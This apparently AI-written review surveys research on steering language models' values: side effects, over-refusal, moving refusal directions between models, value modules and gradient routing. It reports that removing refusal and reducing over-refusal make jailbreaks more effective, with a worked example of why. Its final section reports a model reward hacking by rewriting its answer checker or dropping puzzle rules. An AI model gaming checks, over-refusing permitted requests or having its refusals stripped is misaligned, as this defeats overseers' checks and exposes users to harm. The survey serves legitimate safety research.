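Removing refusal worked best, with ACE and DIM closing more than half of the gap in Llama and Qwen. Steering against invented facts improved Llama's accuracy by roughly 50% with CAA or PCA but had almost no effect in Gemma or Qwen. Steering against bias never closed more than 20% of the gap, so its good ratios mostly reflect small side effects.

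Social behaviours worsened most, with one score falling by 76%. Removing refusal made models more likely to flatter users and prolong conversations, and cut scores on moral judgement by up to 26%. It severely damaged Llama's moral judgement and made Llama agree more with toxic statements, but these effects were negligible in Qwen. Reblitz-Richardson had also found that Llama's moral judgement got worse without refusal.

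Steering against claims that contradict the prompt moved Llama's political answers to the right and Gemma's to the left. Across all the hallucination experiments, the shifts reached 25% to the right and 28% to the left. However, Llama gave neither of the permitted answers to about two-thirds of the political questions, so Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two options instead. Users may therefore notice smaller shifts than these.

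Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to change values without changing abilities, but it partly reflects how the researchers chose their steering settings. They rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. This favours settings that preserve abilities, as does the cap on MMLU losses that Han and colleagues used when steering toward values.

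The side effects also depended on how the researchers found the steering direction. When they steered Llama against invented facts, a direction found with PCA also made the model contradict the prompt less often, while one found with CAA made it do so more often. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that much of the entanglement comes from superposition, in which unrelated features share the same dimensions.

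An improved score can also be misleading. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social bias suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones.

### Three kinds of specificity

Models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes refuse harmless ones too, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four models to reduce this over-refusal and distinguished three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour, in this case refusing harmful requests, stays the same. Robustness specificity means that the related behaviour also holds under unusual conditions, such as a jailbreak.

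The table shows the results for difference-in-means steering. Safety is the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safety, plain requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% → 58% | 55% → 48% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 52% → 86% | 62% → 59% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% → 95% | 49% → 50% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
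| Gemma-2-2B | 35% → 54% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

None of the changes in MMLU scores was statistically significant, and only Llama-3.2-3B became clearly less safe on plain requests. A developer who ran only these tests would probably have approved the steering. But jailbreaks became more effective against every model, even though the examples of behaviour to keep included refusals of harmful requests.

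As a simplified example, suppose a model refuses any request that scores above zero on some internal scale. A plain request for bomb instructions scores 5, the same request with a jailbreak scores 1, and the prop-knife question scores 0.5. Steering that lowers every score by 2 makes the model answer the prop-knife question and still refuse the plain bomb request, which now scores 3. But the jailbroken request falls to −1, so the model answers it too.

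Activations in Qwen fit this account. On a two-dimensional plot, jailbreaks moved the activations for harmful requests toward those for harmless ones. The researchers also found that steering models to rely more on information in the prompt made them less robust, since irrelevant information then misled them more often.

Steering toward harmless traits can weaken refusal as well, according to *Steering Externalities*.

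### Strength and text quality

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tested how steering strength affects longer text. They had 13 models of 0.6 to 70 billion weights summarize chats, news articles and scientific papers. They steered the summaries' topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity with difference-in-means vectors, at strengths from −5 to 5.

Quality fell substantially at strengths beyond about 2 in either direction. The models first invented facts that fit the steering, such as happy events that were not in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target. Larger models tolerated stronger steering. Invented facts were more common when the researchers steered sentiment than readability, so a steered model can lose accuracy while its text still reads well.

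Toxicity was the hardest property to induce. The models usually produced no toxic text until the steering strength exceeded 2, and then they often repeated toxic words in a loop. A test that only counted toxic words would have scored this as success, although the models had mostly stopped writing summaries.

Steering Qwen 32B toward toxicity also made its summaries more negative, but steering it toward negative sentiment did not make them more toxic. Overlap between the two directions cannot explain this difference by itself, because cosine similarity is symmetric. Safety training may suppress toxic text, so that a small push toward toxicity has no visible effect.

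### Angle and length

A strength of 2 can be a small push in one layer and a huge one in another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) explains that the typical length of an activation varies considerably with depth and between model families. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore measures strength relative to that length:

relative strength = length of the push / typical length of an activation

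A push of 10 units is 20% of the typical activation length in a model where that length is 50 units, but only 2% where it is 500. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu and colleagues rescaled each direction to a standard length and tried only whole-number strengths from −3 to 3, so CAA, PCA and LAT may have looked weak in some models partly because the push was too small. This explanation doesn't apply to DIM and ACE, which have no strength setting.

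The same push can also affect two activations of equal length differently. Suppose that both are 10 units long and the push adds 10 units along v:

| Activation before | Activation after | Angle to v | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | (10, 10) | 90° → 45° | 10 → 14.1 |
| (−5, 8.7) | (5, 8.7) | 120° → 60° | 10 → 10 |

The first activation turns by 45 degrees and becomes 41% longer. The second turns by 60 degrees and keeps its length.

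*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separated the effects of an activation's angle and length in seven language models. Probes could detect the tested concepts almost as well when all activations were scaled to the same length, while probes that used only length did little better than chance. The concepts therefore seem to be encoded mostly in the angle. But keeping the length fixed could make strong steering unstable, and allowing modest growth in length reduced the damage to the text with little change in the concept. Some of the damage from steering may therefore come from a poor choice of length, and be weak evidence about whether a value and an ability rely on the same internal mechanisms.

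### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

A developer could also just tell the model how to behave. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models. Another language model gave each answer a score from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept (C), addressing the user's instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

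overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is too, so a fluent answer that ignores the user gets a zero. Prompting averaged 0.89 and the best fine-tuning method 0.74. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, scored 0.54, and difference-in-means steering scored 0.24. Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but scored only 0.10 for steering.

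Newer methods have closed this gap. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) introduced A-PSR, which learns directions for every layer and adjusts the strength at each token to imitate the effect of a prompt. It beat prompting in both Gemma models, although its answers were noticeably less relevant in the smaller one. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that features from sparse autoencoders can also beat simple baselines when the strength is chosen separately for each feature.

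Steering again falls behind prompting when the comparison includes more side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on 15 measures, including knowledge, maths, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No steering method made the model express the target concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing larger side effects overall.

They also tested whether methods trained on English worked with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows changes on the 0-to-2 scales for Gemma-2-2B, with English first and the average for the other languages second. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

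| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

Difference-in-means steering expressed the concept equally well in the other languages, but its side effects more than doubled. As with jailbreaks, testing only under familiar conditions would have missed much of the damage.

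These results may not apply to values, because most of the concepts were much narrower. In the small ConVA study, the steered model put the target value first far more often than a model told to play someone with that value. Braun and colleagues also found that steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models and about equal control in larger ones. In any case, prompting relies on the model's existing ability to follow instructions and doesn't replace part of the model.

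### Reducing the side effects

Siu and colleagues tested conditional steering, which steers a model only when a prompt's activations are similar enough to a stored direction. For refusal, it was as effective as steering with no limit on changes to next-token probabilities, and it caused about as much entanglement as steering with that limit. It worked less well for bias because it steered when it shouldn't have. The test questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the similarity threshold.

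Like ConVA's gate, this approach mainly protects behaviour on prompts where the steering stays off. When Siu and colleagues conditionally steered Llama to avoid contradicting the prompt, the model still became easier to jailbreak, more biased and worse at moral judgement. Braun and colleagues tried a finer-grained version that skipped any token whose activation already showed the target strongly enough, which improved text quality but weakened control.

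Weaker steering involves a similar tradeoff. Halving the steering strength α halves the side effect, α(u·v), but also halves the push toward the target. Reducing α improves the tradeoff only if some of the damage grows faster than α, as it does when strong steering makes text collapse into repetition. When Siu and colleagues removed their limit on changes to next-token probabilities, steering for refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

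Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, and that reversing the direction removed or reversed the gains. We would expect this if the steering direction overlaps with directions that affect those scores, because α(u·v) changes sign with α. General disturbance to the model would tend to lower scores whichever way it is steered, so reversing the direction helps test what causes a side effect.

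Combining weak steering with a prompt seems more promising. Braun and colleagues shifted sentiment in Gemma 12B by about 0.5 using a steering strength of 0.5 and a matching prompt, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift. The combination gave the best balance between control and quality at moderate strengths.

Researchers can also remove the unwanted overlap from the steering direction itself. If u is a direction they want to protect, they can use

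v′ = v − (v·u)u

which has no direct effect on readings along u. If the cosine between v and u is 0.3, v′ keeps 95% of the original length. At 0.8 it keeps only 60%, so isolation costs most when the two properties are hardest to separate.

Goyal and Daumé tested a method of this kind, which makes the over-refusal direction perpendicular to a direction for genuine refusal and then ablates the adjusted direction. Safety under jailbreaks fell by 9–25 percentage points across the four models, compared with 15–28 points for difference-in-means steering. In three of the four models, the method also reduced over-refusal more than difference-in-means steering did, by margins ranging from slight to substantial. But it protects only the properties a developer thinks to include, and later layers can still create side effects.

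A more targeted method is to remove the part of a steering vector that causes the harm. A 2026 workshop paper listed by the Munich Center for Machine Learning uses optimization to find a single direction to remove from the vector. Removing it substantially reduced the loss of safety, even against types of attack not used to find the direction, and preserved the intended steering effect.

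## Carrying a trait from one model to another

Researchers usually steer a model along a direction they found in that same model. If a value were an interchangeable part, its direction would also work in other models. Han and colleagues' value vectors worked in several languages, but always inside one model.

### Why a copied direction fails

The numbers in an activation have no fixed meaning outside their own network. If someone rotates every activation at one layer and adjusts the later weights to undo the rotation, the outputs stay exactly the same, but the old steering vectors now point the wrong way. Murphy and Brostow (2026) explain in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that the rescaling steps in language models restrict changes that preserve the outputs essentially to rotations, but infinitely many rotations are still possible. Two training runs that start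 from different random weights will almost never end up with the same coordinates.

In the toy network from the first section, flattery lay along (0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn moves it to (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to the old direction, so adding the old vector would leave flattery unchanged and shift some other property.

A vector from Qwen2.5-7B, with 3,584 numbers, can't even be added to an activation in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096.

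### Fitting a map between two models

The usual solution is to run both models on the same texts, record their activations and fit a matrix M and an offset b that predict one model's activations from the other's:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

A steering direction v can be translated from one model to another with a map that multiplies activations by a matrix M and adds an offset. Because v is a difference between two activations, the offset cancels and the translated direction is Mv. The texts used to fit the map don't need labels.

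In an early test, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) carried vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour) between models of up to 3 billion weights. According to *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025), Oozeer's team mainly used a nonlinear map, trained it on the same data as the vectors, and had mixed or negative results with maps like the one above.

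Bello and colleagues had more success with a linear map plus an offset, fitted on general text. Mapped this way, a vector from Gemma-2-2B that suppressed refusal worked about as well in Gemma-2-9B as the larger model's own vector, though they tested only 15 answers at each strength. Transfer can be uneven even within a model family. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors between the same two Gemma models to change the language of a reply. The vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

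Directions can also transfer between model families. Murphy and Brostow computed a vector for each of several thousand words, pointing in the direction that most encourages a model to produce that word. They fitted a rotation on the vectors for 6,000 words and used it to carry the vectors for 300 other words between 56 pairs of models from different families. They also checked side effects, since pushing a model toward "dog" should also favour "puppy" over "carburetor". The carried vectors largely reproduced the side effects of the receiving model's own vectors. At middle depth, the two sets of side effects had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.85 for the best linear map.

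Steering seems harder to transfer between models than detection. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred truthfulness and sentiment directions, probes kept 81–91% of their advantage over guessing. In 11 of 12 cases, steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect than the matching probes did. Steering toward "unknown" kept only 30–79% of its effect on uncertain errors. Part of the loss may come from the maps between models, which predicted activations less accurately for the test texts than for neutral text.

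A high success rate can be misleading without a comparison. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a study in which Agarwal tested translated directions on all 20 ordered pairs of five models. The translated directions succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the receiving models' own directions and 65.7% for the study's baseline. The difference between the translated directions and the models' own was not statistically significant.

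### The map needs the right examples

The most extensive test is by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion weights, and fitted a map for each of the 110 ordered pairs. They then added the carried refusal direction to the receiving model and counted how often it refused harmless requests. The table gives the increase in refusals as a share of the increase from adding the receiving model's own refusal direction.

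| Texts used to fit the map | Share of the effect carried |
|---|---|
| School maths problems only | 2% |
| 5,400 questions from nine areas | 54% |
| The same questions plus harmful and harmless requests from other datasets | 88% |
| The same questions plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests from the original datasets | 102% |

Model size and family mattered little once the map between models had suitable examples. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B had 101% of the native effect in Llama-3.1-70B, and the reverse transfer reached 96%. Random directions had at most 1% of the native effect, so simply disturbing the model doesn't explain the result.

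A map can carry a direction from one model to another only if the texts it was trained on vary along that direction. Maths problems hardly differ in how harmful they are, so they reveal almost nothing about where the second model represents harm. Suppose a direction is (1, 1) but the texts vary only in the first number. The map will carry the first number and shrink the second to zero, so the result will be off by 45 degrees even if the two models correspond perfectly.

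Armstrong and colleagues measured this coverage with a score from 0 to 1 that needs no labels from the receiving model. Refusal directions had 99% of the native effect on average when coverage was at least 0.95, but only 4% when it was below 0.8.

This is strong evidence that these models represent refusal in corresponding ways, but weaker evidence that developers could add refusal to a model that lacks it, because the averages include only receiving models whose own refusal direction worked. The researchers excluded Mistral-7B as a receiver because it initially refused only 9% of harmful requests. Even its own refusal direction made it refuse only 20% of harmless requests. A transferred direction seems to rely on a mechanism that the receiving model already has.

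For refusal, the transfer also saves no work. Armstrong and colleagues could use the same 32 requests to find the direction directly in the receiving model. That direction gave 97% of the full native effect, compared with 103% for the carried direction in the same test. Carrying a direction helps more when labels are scarce. A sentiment probe that they carried using ten unlabelled reviews was 9 percentage points more accurate than one they built from ten labelled reviews.

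### A misalignment direction that failed its controls

Results for a broader trait are less encouraging. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models from different families on the insecure code that had made larger models hostile. Syed treated code in answers to 115 questions unrelated to programming as the sign of misalignment.

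Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction removed the code from 21–51 of those answers. In three of the four models, subtracting random directions of the same size had almost no effect. When Syed carried the directions between models, the number of answers with code fell by 13–46 in 6 of the 12 ordered pairs. But random directions, or directions at right angles to the carried one, reduced it by about as much, so the experiment doesn't show that the models shared a misalignment direction.

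The maps may have lacked suitable examples, as in the refusal experiments. Syed also computed the direction differently, by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning on the same questions, so it may partly reflect how each model happened to learn from that training. Finally, almost any push might stop a model from inserting code where it doesn't belong, which would make real transfer hard to detect.

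### An adapter for each pair

Each pair of models needs its own fitted map. A map from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-8B at one layer contains about 14.7 million numbers, while the direction it carries contains 3,584. The same map can carry other directions, but only those its training texts cover.

The map also doesn't determine where to apply the direction or how strongly. Armstrong and colleagues found that refusal steering worked when applied halfway through nearly every model, but in Qwen2.5-72B it worked only when applied three-quarters of the way through. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used maps fitted on harmless inputs to carry safety interventions from smaller to larger models in three families, but they still had to choose the layer and strength separately for each larger model.

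*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) uses such an adapter to restore safety that training on code or maths has weakened. The method takes a safety direction from a well-aligned general model of any family and uses it to steer the specialized model. It outperformed earlier methods by up to 22.2% on safety tests while preserving the specialized skills. But it requires a one-time setup for every combination of subject area and pair of models, with a separate map for each layer.

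Refusal passes the first section's portability test only if a map built with a few well-chosen examples of refusal counts as a general translation. A map built from general questions alone transferred only about half the effect.

### Adding and subtracting weights

Developers can also try to carry a trait in the weights. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, subtracted the weights of the base model Llama 2 from those of its chat version. They then added the difference, which they called a chat vector, to a copy of Llama 2 that had received further pretraining on Chinese text:

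chat vector = W_chat − W_base

W_new = W_Chinese + chat vector

The new model followed instructions and declined inappropriate requests in Chinese, without any chat training in that language. GPT-4 rated its answers to 80 questions an average of 7.03 out of 10, compared with 6.13 for a version fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese examples. The new model's average toxicity score fell from 0.16 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With another Chinese version of Llama, fine-tuning scored higher than the chat vector (7.58 against 7.07), and using both scored highest (7.86).

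A chat vector is the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its base model. It contains everything the model learned in post-training, so it carries the ability to follow instructions along with any values. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a separate safety subspace in this kind of difference and found none.

The method works because both models were trained from the same base model. Swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with their input and output weights, doesn't change what the MLP computes, so the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Separately trained models will therefore have different neurons in the same position, and adding a chat vector from one to the other would apply changes to the wrong neurons. When models start from the same weights, most neurons are likely to keep the same function, as long as further training doesn't change the weights too much.

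Later researchers have moved such weight changes from one version of a model to another, for example from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, according to *GIFT* (2026). Moving them between unrelated models takes more work. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) filters a weight change using the receiving model's gradients, which can be computed from a handful of examples, but reports a large gap between transported changes and real fine-tuning. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses rotations between the models' activation spaces to carry weight changes between models of different widths.

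### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found a way to pass on a trait that seems to need no adapter, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and extend the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then continues sequences of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output containing anything but numbers and separators. They fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the system prompt, and ask it for its favourite animal. The student often names the teacher's favourite.

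Cloud's team found that this generally worked only when teacher and student started from the same base model or closely matched ones. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose that the two models start with identical weights and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs shift by approximately Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small training step to imitate those outputs, its weights change by

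s = ηJᵀ(Jd)

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

s · d = η‖Jd‖²

This can't be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student away from it, whatever the inputs, and usually moves the student closer.

For example, suppose a model has two weights. Its number output is their sum, and its preference for cats depends only on the second weight. If the teacher's weights change by (1, 2), its number output rises by 3. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 3 × (1, 1) = (0.3, 0.3), so its preference for cats rises even though it trained only on numbers. Suppose another student has a different base, whose number output is the first weight minus the second. Training it to imitate the same rise of 3 changes its weights by (0.3, −0.3), so its preference for cats falls.

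The theorem doesn't determine how strong the effect will be. It also assumes a teacher whose weights have changed, but the teacher in the cat experiment differs from the student only in its prompt.

In practice, trait transfer is fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA and varied the rank, which sets how many weights LoRA adds. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all. Ranks that were too low or too high weakened the effect, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They also found the effect in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

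The student also had to see a familiar system prompt. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves, using the best rank for each combination. The rate before training was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |
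| "You are ChatGPT…" | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |

When Nief and colleagues applied the added weights only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the effect on cat and eagle preferences remained. The student model had learned something closer to a response to that cue than a general preference.

Subliminal learning suggests that the link between a trait and a model's other outputs depends heavily on that model's weights. The same number sequences can give one student model a preference for cats and leave a student built on a different base model unaffected. The successful transfer of refusal directions between models is compatible with this, because fitting a map between two models requires running both on the same texts, which shows how their activations correspond. Number sequences don't reveal that correspondence, so the student's weights have to match the teacher's from the start.

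## Building the value component as a separate module

Researchers can move a refusal direction from one model to another, but each pair of models needs its own adapter, and steering with such directions often changes other behaviour. A developer could instead build the value component as a separate module from the start, as chess programmers do with an engine's evaluation function.

### A value module beside a frozen model

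Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) built such a component for language models, the Stable Value Guidance Transformer (SVGT), in *Toward Stable Value Alignment*. They argue that values in the residual stream are fragile because every layer changes the stream to suit the task. SVGT therefore leaves the language model's weights frozen and adds a small network that checks for harmful text and guides the model away from it.

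The first part of this network, the encoder, reads the model's activations at one layer, such as layer 20 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. It compresses them into a vector z of 128 or 256 numbers, in what the researchers call the value space:

z = R(f_u(h) + λ · CrossAttn(f_c(h), f_c(h_p)))

Here h summarizes the current activations, and h_p summarizes those for the prompt. The network f_u scores the text alone, while the term with f_c scores it in light of the prompt. The prompt matters because "mix them together" is harmless advice about flour and eggs but not about bleach and ammonia. The number λ sets the weight of this second score, and R refines the result.

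Next, a discriminator computes a score D(z) = w·z + b, which is positive when the text seems harmful. SVGT lowers the score by moving z against its gradient. With the default settings, the correction is

Δz = −s w / ‖w‖², where s is D(z) if that is positive and 0 otherwise

Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −6 and z = (2, 1). The score is 4, so the correction is −4 × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.48, −0.64), which brings the score to zero. ConVA used much the same calculation to find its smallest sufficient push. Because w is the same for every input, the correction always points the same way and only its length varies. The value space may have 256 dimensions, but the correction depends on only one number from it, the score for how harmful the text seems.

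SVGT uses this correction to produce five to ten extra vectors, called bridge tokens, instead of adding it to the model's activations. It inserts them after the prompt in the layers above the one the encoder reads, and the model attends to them as it writes, much as it attends to the prompt. Each bridge token is h plus a learned mixture of h and the correction. Every five tokens, SVGT recomputes the bridge tokens and blends 20% of the new version with 80% of the old one, so the guidance can adapt to the answer without changing abruptly.

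The researchers trained the encoder and discriminator on texts labelled harmful or harmless, first using the texts alone and then pairing them with prompts. They then froze both and trained the part that writes the bridge tokens to make the model reproduce safe answers while keeping the discriminator's score low.

### Fewer harmful answers at a moderate cost

Chen and colleagues tested SVGT on GPT-2, Qwen2-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, using 1,000 attack prompts from HarmBench, a standard test of whether a model resists harmful requests. SVGT reduced the rate of successful attacks by 72–80%. The table compares SVGT with other methods on Mistral-7B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

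| Method | Successful attacks | Refusals | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 18.4% | 5.60 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 38.8% | 55.6% | 5.69 |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 35.5% | 72.3% | 8.28 |
| Steering chosen attention heads (ITI) | 34.4% | 67.6% | 10.31 |
| Steering with a learned value model (RE-Control) | 28.7% | 68.7% | 8.77 |
| SVGT | 17.2% | 92.0% | 5.52 |

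Perplexity was less steady in Llama-3.2-3B, where SVGT raised it from 6.71 to 7.34, but the two steering methods raised it further, to 9.54 and 11.01. SVGT also made Llama 52–65% slower, while using only 3% more memory.

Much of the advantage over steering seems to come from the bridge tokens themselves. Adding the same correction directly to Llama's residual stream raised perplexity to 10.28 and produced more harmful answers than using bridge tokens did. A model trained to attend to a prompt can probably use or ignore a few extra tokens more easily than it can handle a direct change to its activations.

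### How independent the module is

Part of the safety evidence comes from the module's own discriminator. The paper's headline result, a drop of over 70% in "harmful scores", uses the discriminator's estimate of how harmful each answer is, which the researchers had trained the bridge tokens to lower. Even by this measure, the drop was only 45–53% for three of the four models on one of the two datasets.

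The HarmBench results are more convincing because a separate classifier judged them. On a sample of 100 prompts, that classifier and three other outside judges put the success rate of attacks on Llama at 63–67% without SVGT and 19–21% with it. The module also reduced attack success on two datasets not used in its training, from 42% to 22% on XSTest and from 67% to 23% on ToxicChat, with 100 prompts from each.

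Perplexity is a weak measure of ability, since a model can predict ordinary text well and still make arithmetic mistakes. Half of the test text also came from the evaluation set of a collection whose training set the researchers had used for SVGT. In more direct tests on Llama, reported in an appendix, accuracy fell from 55% to 53% on 1,000 MMLU questions and from 64% to 61% on 500 GSM8K maths problems. Differences this small could be due to chance. The share of 250 harmless but sensitive requests that the model wrongly refused rose from 14.8% to 16.4%, an increase of about four requests.

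These results are encouraging, but SVGT, like ConVA's gate, protects abilities partly by doing little on harmless questions, where its correction is close to zero.

The module also seems to add a habit of refusing more than a general concern about harm. When a user asked Llama how to make a bomb, the bridge tokens raised the probability that the answer would begin with "I" by 46 percentage points, which steered it toward a standard first-person refusal. The module also raised the refusal rate of GPT-2, which has had no safety training, from 3.1% to 76.5%, so it is enough to produce refusals. But it didn't give GPT-2 the understanding to refuse the right thing. When a user asked for a script that secretly mines cryptocurrency on someone else's computer, GPT-2 declined to explain what a trading platform was.

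Prefix tuning, a simpler method, achieved much of this. Developers train a few fixed vectors for the model to attend to, with no encoder reading its activations. Chen and colleagues tested it with the same number of vectors and the same safety loss as SVGT. Prefix tuning cut attack success in Llama from 67.0% to 31.5%, and SVGT cut it to 18.5%. The fixed vectors therefore gave nearly three-quarters of the improvement, and the changing guidance from the value space gave the rest.

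The frozen model keeps whatever values it already had. SVGT also depends on that model to represent harm, because the encoder has no other input. On ToxicChat, the encoder's score for ranking harmful text above harmless text fell from 0.96 to 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. A simple probe scored only 0.55, but the encoder's drop still means that the value space shifts with the kind of conversation. According to Chen and colleagues, the discriminator fails in about 10% of cases, especially when role-play or several steps of reasoning hide the harm.

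Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could swap modules to suit different cultures or users. But they trained a module for each language model, and every module covered only safety. Nobody has shown that a module for honesty could replace one for safety, or that a module could work in a second model without retraining. An encoder trained on one model's activations would have the same problem in a second model as a copied steering vector, because the two models' coordinates would not match.

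### Confining what a model learns

SVGT is added to a finished model, whereas gradient routing controls where a model stores what it learns during training. Normally, each training example can change almost any weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) set parts of the gradient to zero for selected examples, so that those examples could change only a chosen region of the network. Developers can later delete that region.

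In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 303 million weights and routed the learning for the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. After training, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Texas", although the researchers had not routed those words. Increasing the number made the model write about California.

Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related material "absorption". Once the labelled examples have built useful features in the chosen region, the model also uses those features on similar unlabelled examples. This leaves less error to correct, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. Absorption matters because nobody can label every relevant document in a training set.

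Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed an improved version, called selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Labelled examples change only the dedicated weights. The method also switches those weights off on some ordinary examples, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. The researchers tried to confine biology knowledge to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer of a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia.

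After the researchers deleted those weights, the model was worse at biology than models with the same level of general knowledge whose training data had the biology articles filtered out. The method required the equivalent of about 5–6% more computing. Relearning biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 for a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

The method also worked well when some labels were missing. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

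*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several removable modules in one model, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The approach still worked in models of up to 5 billion weights. Each module holds a kind of knowledge or skill, so the results show that developers can separate some abilities from others, but not that they can separate values from abilities.

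### Two goals and a cheating habit

The original gradient routing paper includes a small experiment on goals. An agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost, and the researchers wanted it to reach the diamond. They could see which one it reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares they could check. Ordinary training taught the agent to avoid ghosts on checked squares and go to nearby ghosts on unchecked ones.

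With gradient routing, each labelled episode changed only a diamond module or a ghost module, depending on where the agent ended up. The researchers then ran the agent with only the diamond module. With 5% of squares checked, it did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much checking. The tendencies to seek cheese and the top-right corner happened to be partly separate in the maze-solving network, whereas here the researchers separated two goals deliberately, though in a tiny network with a very simple task.

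In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used routing to try to confine reward hacking, a value-related behaviour, in Qwen3-8B. They froze the model's original weights and added two sets of neurons to every MLP, one to keep and one to delete. They then trained the model on number puzzles in which it also had to return the code that checked its answer, so it could cheat by changing that code.

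An automatic monitor caught only one kind of cheating, replacing the check with one that always passes. When the researchers penalized this, the model learned to remove one of the puzzle's rules instead, which it did in about 26% of its attempts. With routing, attempts the monitor flagged kept their reward but changed only the neurons marked for deletion. The model cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training and almost never after the researchers deleted those neurons. Its rate of honest solutions was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

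Without routing, deleting the same neurons left the model cheating in about 22% of attempts, so the deletion alone doesn't explain the result. Qwen3-8B may have avoided the other ways of cheating only because the first one already earned full reward.

Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on examples of programming work, half of which contained cheating. They had labelled only a fifth of the cheating examples. After deletion, the model never cheated on 99 new tasks when the prompt told it to, while the untrained model cheated on about 30% of them. The results were less clear on ordinary prompts. The model rarely cheated, but so did the version without routing, which also solved more tasks. The researchers ran each method only once.

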